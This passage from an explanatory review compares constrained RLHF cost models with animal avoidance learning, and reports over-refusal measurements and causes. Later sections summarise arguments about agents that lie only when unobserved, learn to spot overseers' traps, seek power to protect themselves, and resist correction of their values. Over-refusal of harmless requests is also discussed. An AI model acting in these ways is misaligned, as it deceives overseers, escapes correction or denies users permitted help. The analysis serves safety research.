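A difference of 2 means that people should prefer the first response 88% of the time. The cost model works the same way for harm, but its training also uses the labels. For each pair, it minimises:

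$$-\log\sigma\left(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\right) - \log\sigma\left(s_w C(y_w)\right) - \log\sigma\left(s_l C(y_l)\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The label $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, so harmful responses should get costs above zero and harmless ones costs below zero. The language model $\pi$ then learns to solve:

$$\max_\pi\ E\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\left[C(x,y)\right] \le \tau$$

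The limit $\tau$ is normally 0. As in other constrained methods, training adjusts a cost multiplier $\lambda$ and favours responses with a high $R - \lambda C$.

Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a fuller, better-structured answer. Annotators should rank the answer higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness. The scores below are invented to show how the multiplier determines which response is preferred.

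| Response | Reward | Cost | Total when $\lambda$ is 0 | Total when $\lambda$ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Full answer | 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The refusal scores higher overall once $\lambda$ exceeds one third. The cost model scores a response after it is written, whereas a critic predicts such scores in advance. In the comparison with animals, the cost model is therefore more like the shock than the expectation of a shock.

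After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on Dai and colleagues' test prompts. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and counting how many it declines. A typical example is a programmer asking how to "kill" a computer process. The test set XSTest contains 250 such prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. The harmful prompts are necessary because a model that answered everything would have no over-refusals.

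Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The company tested each model both alone through its programming interface (API) and with the instructions it adds on its consumer site, claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: API | Harmful requests handled safely: claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai |
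|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The added instructions made every model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. In an earlier comparison by Anthropic, Sonnet 5 likewise refused malicious coding requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. However, over-refusal does not always increase with safety. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests as safely as Fable 5 and refused fewer harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 refused the most harmless requests without being the safest model.

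These low rates do not include requests blocked by the separate classifiers on the released models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of its tasks to an older model, and another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. Users experience such blocks as over-refusal, but they come from a filter that the company can adjust rather than from anything the language model has learned to avoid.

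### What splitting the signals changes

Once training has settled on a multiplier, reward and cost act as a single number. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this fact to make a finished model safer without retraining it. They estimate $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts and then, in the simplest version, generate several responses and choose the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. They also prove that for any fixed $\lambda$ the best policy is:

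$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ controls how far the new policy may move from it. A single signal equal to $r - \lambda c$ would therefore produce the same refusals. Splitting the signal can still matter for the judgements people give, how training finds the weight $\lambda$, and the errors of the cost model.

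Dai and colleagues provide some evidence on the first two. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

The researchers also combined the scores of the separate reward and cost models with a fixed weight, testing seven values from 0.01 to 100. This is close to the comparison missing from Wang and Uchibe's robot experiments. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adaptive multiplier. In theory, some fixed weight should match the adaptive multiplier's final result, so its advantage may come from adjusting the weight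 during training, or the best fixed weight may lie between those tested. The experiment compares ways of setting the weight, and its helpfulness win rates don't measure how often each model refused harmless requests.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of rewarding a model and did measure refusals. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to reason before answering. Their method, TARS, rewarded the model for safe answers on harmful prompts and for completing the task on harmless ones. In the alternative, a general preference model supplied the reward for every prompt.

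Each training run used 2,000 prompts, between 10% and 90% of them harmful. Kim and colleagues measured safety under four kinds of attack on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and measured willingness to answer on the harmless part of XSTest. In their plots, the curves for the two designs lie close together, so at a given level of safety the model refused about as often with one reward as with two. Separate rewards did give a wider range, which let developers choose a safer model if they accepted more refusals. These results support a weaker claim than the one Kim and colleagues make, which is that separate rewards expand the trade-off between safety and refusal.

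Unlike Safe RLHF, TARS never scores one response for both helpfulness and harm, which also limits the comparison. The trainers decide beforehand which kind of prompt each response answers, so they have already done the hard part of avoiding over-refusal, which is telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) divides the reward differently, between the model's reasoning and its final answer. Kim and Kumar found that the reasoning of current open models is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision to refuse, and does little to work out whether an ambiguous request is harmful. Their score for each model combines its safety under attack with the share of harmless prompts it answered in three test sets.

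| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, the same two rewards added together | 0.910 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, no separate reward for reasoning | 0.892 |
| TARS with 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |

Adding the two rewards lost some of the benefit, because the model could not learn from the total which part of its output had earned the reward. This is evidence for giving feedback on the right part of a response, but only indirect evidence for separating helpfulness from harm. The combined score is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven results. For example, a model with 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for willingness to answer would score 0.906, above one with 0.9 for both.

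### Cost models that misjudge harmless answers

A separate harm signal causes over-refusal most directly when the cost model is faulty. Suppose an answer to the programmer's question has a reward of 4 and a cost of −1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. With $\lambda$ at 1, subtracting cost from reward gives 5 for the answer and 2 for the refusal, so the answer scores higher. If the cost model instead gives the answer a cost of 3 because of the word "kill", the answer's total falls to 1 and the refusal scores higher.

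Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that training on comparisons makes such errors likely. When annotators compare two harmless answers, the cost model still has to rank one of them as worse. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's cost above zero.

Whether this happens depends on how often the loss function uses each label. If all the scores start at zero, each comparison pushes the worst-ranked answer's score up with a gradient of size 0.5, and each use of its label pushes the score down by the same amount. If the label counts once, four comparisons push up and one label pushes down, so the score rises. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, however, the labels appear in every comparison, so the upward and downward gradients start out equal, and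 the upward one weakens as the other scores fall. The argument therefore applies fully only to cost models that use each label once or use no labels.

Pandit and colleagues also report errors by the Safe RLHF cost model. It gave a harmful score of 0.80 to an answer that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith, and 0.70 to a refusal that described a request as dangerous and unethical. In a test on 1,000 responses, it recognised only 86 as safe, although human reviewers had confirmed that at least 714 were. Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to sensitivity to keywords. But the model rates nearly everything as harmful, including refusals, so its zero point may instead be in the wrong place for these prompts. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified 85.83% of responses correctly on their own data.

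The proposed replacement learns from labels alone and scores each response between 0 and 1, so two harmless answers can both score near 0. A fixed penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Reward and cost stay separate, so the criticism is of how the cost model learns, not of the split itself.

The effect on over-refusal was small. Human reviewers judged that the model trained with Safe RLHF correctly answered 221 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with 225 for the model trained with the replacement. If the original cost model was as biased as Pandit and colleagues found, the bias did not lead to many more refusals, possibly because a cost model that also penalises refusals gives the language model little incentive to refuse.

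Even an accurate cost model can encourage refusals if it ranks them as safer than harmless answers. Costs in Safe RLHF can fall below zero, unlike those in the robot tasks, so whenever $\lambda$ is positive, training rewards the model for making an already harmless response even safer. With the correct costs in the programmer's example, the refusal would score higher than the answer once $\lambda$ passed 4. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a negative cost on one prompt could also offset a harmful response to another.

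### A deliberately pessimistic limit

A second possible cause is a strict limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tighten the limit on purpose, because a model that meets it on the training prompts may exceed it on new ones. During training, the model has to satisfy:

$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le \tau$$

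The number $K$ grows with the confidence required and shrinks with the amount of data. If the average cost is −1, the standard deviation is 5 and $K$ is 0.3, the left side is −1 + 0.3 × 5 = 0.5, so the model exceeds a limit of 0 that it would have met under Safe RLHF. The algorithm then tests the trained model's safety on prompts kept out of training. If the upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

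This pessimism did not make the model less helpful overall. GPT-4 compared the pessimistic and Safe RLHF versions of Llama3.2-3B on 100 new prompts. It judged the pessimistic version more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. This is evidence against a large loss of helpfulness, but it does not measure over-refusal, because an average can hide refusals of harmless requests.

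The guarantee also depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs using comparisons but not the labels, and comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged but could move harmless responses above the limit. Pandit and colleagues' criticism therefore applies more strongly to this method than to the original Safe RLHF.

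### Overgeneralisation or avoidance

Over-refusal fits part of the definition of excessive avoidance, since the model gives up helpfulness where there is no danger. Animals' avoidance can sustain itself, but over-refusal may have a simpler cause. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse harmless ones because they share words or subjects with the training examples, and it has not been trained on examples that distinguish the two.

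Several of Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained the model on harmful prompts alone, its responses became short and it began refusing harmless requests too. Refusing was a successful policy in that training because there were no harmless prompts for which it would have been a mistake. Increasing the share of harmful prompts raised both safety and refusals. Adding harmless prompts that looked harmful reduced refusals while maintaining safety.

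Self-sustaining avoidance is also less likely in language models because of how they learn. An animal can stay away from a place, but a language model does not choose its training prompts, so trainers can keep asking about household chemicals however often it refuses. If developers leave the model's weights unchanged after release, it will continue to refuse, but its refusals cannot reinforce themselves.

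The model can still get stuck refusing during reinforcement learning, because it learns only from responses it writes. In TARS, the model generates eight responses to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all eight are refusals, it gets no evidence that an answer would have earned a higher reward.

| Chance that a response answers the question | Chance of at least one answer in eight responses |
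|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

A model that wrongly refuses half the time would soon learn to refuse less, while one that wrongly refuses 99.9% of the time could keep doing so for a long time. This hot stove effect could occur with one signal or two. The drop in refusals in the TARS experiments suggests the model still answered often enough to learn.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could start with a model that refuses nearly all harmless questions on one subject. They would make three copies and train each on those questions, rewarding helpful answers without penalizing harm. The first copy would learn only from its own responses. For the second, they would replace one refusal in eight with a helpful answer from another model, much as experimenters block a rat's avoidance response. The third would receive the same number of supplied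 answers, but to harmless questions on other subjects, to control for general practice in answering.

If over-refusal is just overgeneralisation, all three copies should improve once the harmless questions appear in training, and the first should not lag far behind. If avoidance sustains itself, the first and third copies should keep refusing while the second recovers, and the gap should be widest for the questions the model refused most often at the start.

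Researchers could also test the effect of separating the signals by training two starting models, one with separate helpfulness and harm signals and one with both combined into a single score, using the same relative weights in each. They would then match the two models for how often they refuse. If separate signals make avoidance more persistent, the model trained with them should recover more slowly.

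## Where the brain and the cost critic differ

Over-refusal in language models and avoidance in animals may have different causes. The brain's aversive system and an artificial cost critic also differ in most of their parts.

| Part | Aversive system in a brain | Cost critic in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Pain and innate drives, which evolution shaped | A cost function or labelled examples, which a designer chose |
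| Response | Ready-made reflexes such as freezing and withdrawal, plus learned actions | A number that changes the policy |
| Link to reward learning | Shared and overlapping circuits | Usually a separate network or output |
| Balance with reward | Shifts with uncertainty and bodily need | Usually a fixed limit |
| Learning over time | Lasts for life | Mostly ends before deployment |

### Signals, reflexes and limits

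*NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that an animal's rewards arise inside its body, have many components and change over its life. Many are also homeostatic, so their value depends on what the body lacks. Water, for example, is rewarding only while a person is thirsty. A cost function is usually a fixed rule, so a robot gets the same penalty for its hundredth collision as for its first. But a designer can penalize anything a machine can measure, including an injury to someone else.

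Animals can react to some dangers without having learned about them. An essay in Asterisk describes the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects signs of threat before the cortex has finished processing the scene. A cost critic has no such reflexes, and its estimates affect behaviour only through the policy.

*Brain-SAD* describes an earlier driving system, FNI-RL, that subtracts a fear value from the value of each action. The fear depends only on the current situation, so it lowers every action's value equally and doesn't produce a withdrawal reflex. If overtaking is worth 8, braking is worth 6 and the fear is 5, the results are 3 and 1, so overtaking still has the higher value. In the model of Mahajan and colleagues, fear of a place favours withdrawal over other actions. FNI-RL also limits the total fear over time, which can steer the car away from frightening situations,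 but this treats fear as an ordinary bounded cost.

*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) comes closer to the biology by running fast, reflexive responses alongside instrumental learning. It notes that researchers do not yet know how the two kinds of prediction combine to shape a decision.

In brains, learning to reach safety uses some of the same dopamine circuits as learning to gain reward. Engineers can give a cost critic its own network, then inspect, retrain or remove it without changing the reward critic. Neuroscientists can rarely separate the two kinds of learning this cleanly in an animal.

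Bodily need also changes how an animal weighs danger. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives the example of a zebra deciding whether to drink at a waterhole with crocodiles, where the right choice depends on how thirsty it is. An engineer may not want this flexibility. A delivery robot should not accept a higher risk of hitting a pedestrian because its battery is low.

A shifting balance can also make an agent hard to test. Howard describes a planner whose weight on risk jumps after a bad outcome and then decays, so it chooses differently in the same physical situation. In the two-path example, the agent takes the risky path as long as it multiplies punishments by less than 1.5. If a bad outcome raises the multiplier to 3 and it then falls by 20% per trip, the agent takes the safe path for four trips and then returns to the risky one. A tester who watched only those four trips would think the agent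 is more cautious than it is.

### Learning after deployment

Animals keep learning about danger throughout their lives. According to Asterisk, no current AI system learns fully continuously, and what a system has learned is fixed once training ends. Designers can then discard both critics in an actor–critic agent, because only the actor selects actions. After that, the agent cannot learn about new hazards or unlearn avoidance it acquired in training.

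A memory can partly make up for this. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, simulated agents that cannot safely discover how fast their bodies wear out, because every test causes more wear. (Nociception means detecting damage to the body.) The agents' settings stay fixed, but each agent receives a pain signal that rises with the activity causing the damage. Each agent has to keep its expected pain below a ceiling and can find out how much an activity hurts only by doing it.

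Suppose three jobs pay 10, 8 and 4 and cause pain of 6, 5 and 1. The pain ceiling is 2. The agent assumes that untried jobs are painless, so it takes the best-paid job on the first day and the next best on the second. If it remembers only the previous day's pain, it returns to the first job on the third day because that job looks painless again. If it remembers the pain of both jobs, it moves to the third job and stays there.

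Maass tested this on the knees of 2,000 simulated floor layers. Without the signal, the workers lasted until an average age of 55.2. With the signal and a lasting memory, they lasted until 59.6, and their career output rose from 33.7 to 36.1. Workers who felt pain but forgot it after a day lasted only about one year longer than those without the signal. Sparing the knee from the first day extended working life further, to 61.5, but output was lower, at 34.4.

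### The case for borrowing from brains

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes that researchers work out the brain's reward function, build the useful parts into AI systems, and leave out drives such as aggression and power-seeking. It illustrates the benefit with a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An agent with homeostatic drives would get less and less reward from each additional paperclip, and one with human social drives would have a reason to avoid causing suffering.

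One way to find the reward function is to work backwards from dopamine. If researchers know the prediction error and the animal's values, they can rearrange the equation for $\delta$:

$$r_{t+1} = \delta_t + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

In the earlier example of a room valued at 5 with an error of 3, adding the two recovers the reward of 8. The roadmap warns that dopamine signals differ between neurons and depend on the animal's internal state. In the "monster" experiments, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged, so a researcher who used this method and read every rise as a positive error would wrongly conclude that the mice found the charge rewarding.

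Another method compares brain activity with artificial networks trained for different goals, in the hope that the closest match will reveal the brain's goal. So far, researchers cannot distinguish many of these goals this way. In one case the roadmap cites, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses equally well in people who spoke only English.

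These methods concern what the brain finds rewarding, and they do not depend on a separate learner for punishment. The roadmap does criticise the usual practice of adding several objectives with fixed weights, because one objective tends to dominate. It proposes training agents on a series of tasks modelled on evolution, then testing them on conflicts between reward and risk. Agents would do well on these tests if their choices resembled those of animals and people. However, an agent could meet that standard by copying human faults, such as difficulty holding back to gain a reward.

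Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and starts life with almost no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem.

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6 Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, each of which predicts a different signal from the steering subsystem, such as a taste or the release of a stress hormone. One predicts valence, the brain's overall judgement of whether a thought is good or bad. The steering subsystem can use this prediction or override it.

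In Byrnes's example, an animal has learned to expect something bad from a salty taste and then becomes short of salt. The valence predictor still forecasts something bad, but another predictor forecasts salt, which the steering subsystem now treats as good. A critic that stored only a total value would have to relearn it. If salt was worth −5 before the shortage and is worth 5 during it, a critic with a learning rate of 0.1 would need seven tastes to make the stored value positive, and an animal that avoided salt would never take them.

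This theory supports keeping separate predictions, but it does not divide them into reward and punishment sets. The predictors cover many kinds of outcome, and a single overall valence determines whether a thought is kept. Byrnes also compares the two subsystems to interconnected gears in one machine and advises against thinking of them as rival agents.

He presents the model as his own view, not as settled neuroscience. Asterisk cites some support for it from fruit flies. These insects have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which supply different compartments of the brain region where the flies learn associations. This is evidence for many training signals, but only indirect evidence for a separate aversive one.

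Byrnes is mainly interested in the drives behind compassion and respect for norms. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that reinforcement learning textbooks devote a few paragraphs to choosing the reward function and nearly all their other pages to maximising it.

### The objection from evolutionary purpose

Evolution selected aversive systems because they helped animals survive and reproduce, which doesn't necessarily make the animals safe for others. A frightened animal may bite, for example. Maass's pain signal has the same limitation because it protects the agent's own body, not the people nearby.

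Copying this kind of self-protection could make an AI system more dangerous. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design with a fixed "intrinsic cost" that would include pain, hunger and instinctive fears as well as social drives. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objects that a capable AI would then have a motive to gain power over anyone who might hurt it or fail to recharge it. He argues that treating it well would not solve the problem, because an agent without kind motives of its own may cooperate only while doing so is useful.

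In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself. That principle departs from biology, but they still suggest starting from the drives that mammals share, such as attachment and play, and letting an AI refine its understanding of human values by observing people.

Defenders of borrowing from the brain reply that engineers can choose what to copy. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* accepts that people fight wars and favour their own groups, and recommends copying particular useful properties instead of whole brains. One of its authors repeats this advice in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* But the article lists how brains balance competing rewards among the things scientists understand poorly, so engineers do not yet have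 a good description of that balance to copy.

Evolution has also produced drives that protect others, including parents' instinct to care for their young. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports LeCun's view that hard-coded rules, such as not running people over, could do for AI what parental instincts do for animals. But parents favour their own offspring, so an AI would need a much broader version of this instinct.

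The designer of a cost critic can avoid the problem more directly by choosing what counts as a cost. For a self-driving car, the cost could include injuries to pedestrians but not damage to the car. The evolutionary objection is therefore strong against copying an animal's pain signal but weak against estimating costs and rewards separately.

### Harms that the signal misses

A learner can avoid a harm only if its punishment signal detects that harm or the learner can connect it to one the signal does detect. Byrnes gives the example of a large spider in *Reward function design a starter pack*. An innate circuit can detect a spider in view, but not one that the animal has reason to believe is hidden nearby. If the punishment stopped whenever the spider was out of sight, the animal would learn to stop it by closing its eyes.

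Suppose a cost critic has learned to assign a cost of 10 to a visible spider, and assigns 8 to a hidden one because the two situations are similar. If the cost signal is zero each time the spider is hidden and does not bite, a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the estimate for a hidden spider to about 1 after 20 occasions. Byrnes suggests that brains prevent this with learned predictors that feed into the punishment signal itself, so that the thought of a hidden spider is also unpleasant. The cost model in Safe RLHF is similar in that it can assign a cost to a response that no annotator has seen.

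Learned signals can also be wrong. Byrnes imagines building LeCun's social drives by training a model to score video for human joy, praise and pain. An AI could score highly by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, since they would praise it and feel no pain. A separate cost critic would not penalize this, because the cost model would detect no harm.

### Avoiding the penalty instead of the harm

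An agent may also learn to avoid punishment while continuing to cause harm. Anthropic's *Reward tampering* uses the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an AI system's training but not its spirit. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught.

Suppose a lie gains an agent 2, getting caught costs 10, and the agent can tell when anyone is checking.

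| | Someone is checking | Nobody is checking |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the lie | 2 | 2 |
| Cost that the critic learns | 10 | 0 |
| Total | −8 | 2 |

The agent learns to lie only when nobody is checking. Increasing the penalty to 1,000 changes only the first column. Separating cost from reward does not help either, because undetected lies add nothing to the recorded cost, so the agent could keep telling them and still meet a cost limit of zero.

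Overseers could set traps that look like safe opportunities to break the rules. Byrnes recommends using them as a check, but expects an agent to get better at recognising traps without losing its wish to break the rules. He compares such an agent to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes and would still leave if the guards were gone and the door was open.

Commenters on the essay have questioned how likely this outcome is. One argues that slow schemes for gaining power may never produce reward within the limited period that training covers, and that overseers need only be good enough to prevent systematic exploitation. Byrnes replies that a capable planner can care about results far beyond the period its training covers. He adds that his claim concerns what the AI would want to do, whether or not it got the chance.

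Byrnes's proposed solution is also based on the brain. He thinks human social drives respond to thoughts as well as actions, which would explain why people can feel ashamed of something nobody else knows about. An AI version would base part of the reward on the system's internal activity. Another commenter objects that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, and Byrnes agrees that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some rewards of this type.

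Agents may also resist correction. People often refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding, and some take medicines that block a drug's effects. Byrnes uses this example in *Reward function design a starter pack* to show how learned values can override the reward function and even lead an agent to change it. This is sensible for the person, but a designer could lose control of an AI that protected its current values this way. A cost critic would discourage such resistance only if the resistance counted as a cost.

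### Which differences matter to an engineer

Three differences between the cost critic and the brain need not be a problem for engineers. A cost multiplier can keep an agent within its limit even if no neuron computes one. Separate networks for reward and cost are useful even though the brain's reward and punishment circuits overlap. A fixed limit is also easier to check than one that changes with bodily need.

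The cost critic's lack of reflexes matters when the first mistake could be fatal. Engineers can add a simple override, such as automatic braking, without modelling fear. But they must make sure the override suits the situation, since a machine that always stops when it detects danger could stop on a railway crossing.

Maass finds that learning about harm after deployment, through a pain signal, helps a machine only if the danger varies unpredictably between individuals, is easy to avoid and does serious harm if ignored. In his simulations, the signal kept a care robot that met these conditions in service for 323 months instead of 51, but gave a rover that did not meet them little advantage over simple caution. Prior training can also provide much of the signal's benefit. Floor-laying agents that had trained across many simulated bodies gained only 0.65 years from the signal, and their output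 fell. A lasting memory of pain shortened even the care robot's service by 34 months.

The comparison between the brain and the cost critic has to be more accurate when researchers use it to predict disorders, because avoidance sustains itself only in an agent whose choices affect what it learns. An agent with fixed weights and no lasting memory cannot acquire a new phobia after deployment. Adding a memory of harm would let it adapt to new dangers, but one bad experience could then make it avoid a safe option permanently.
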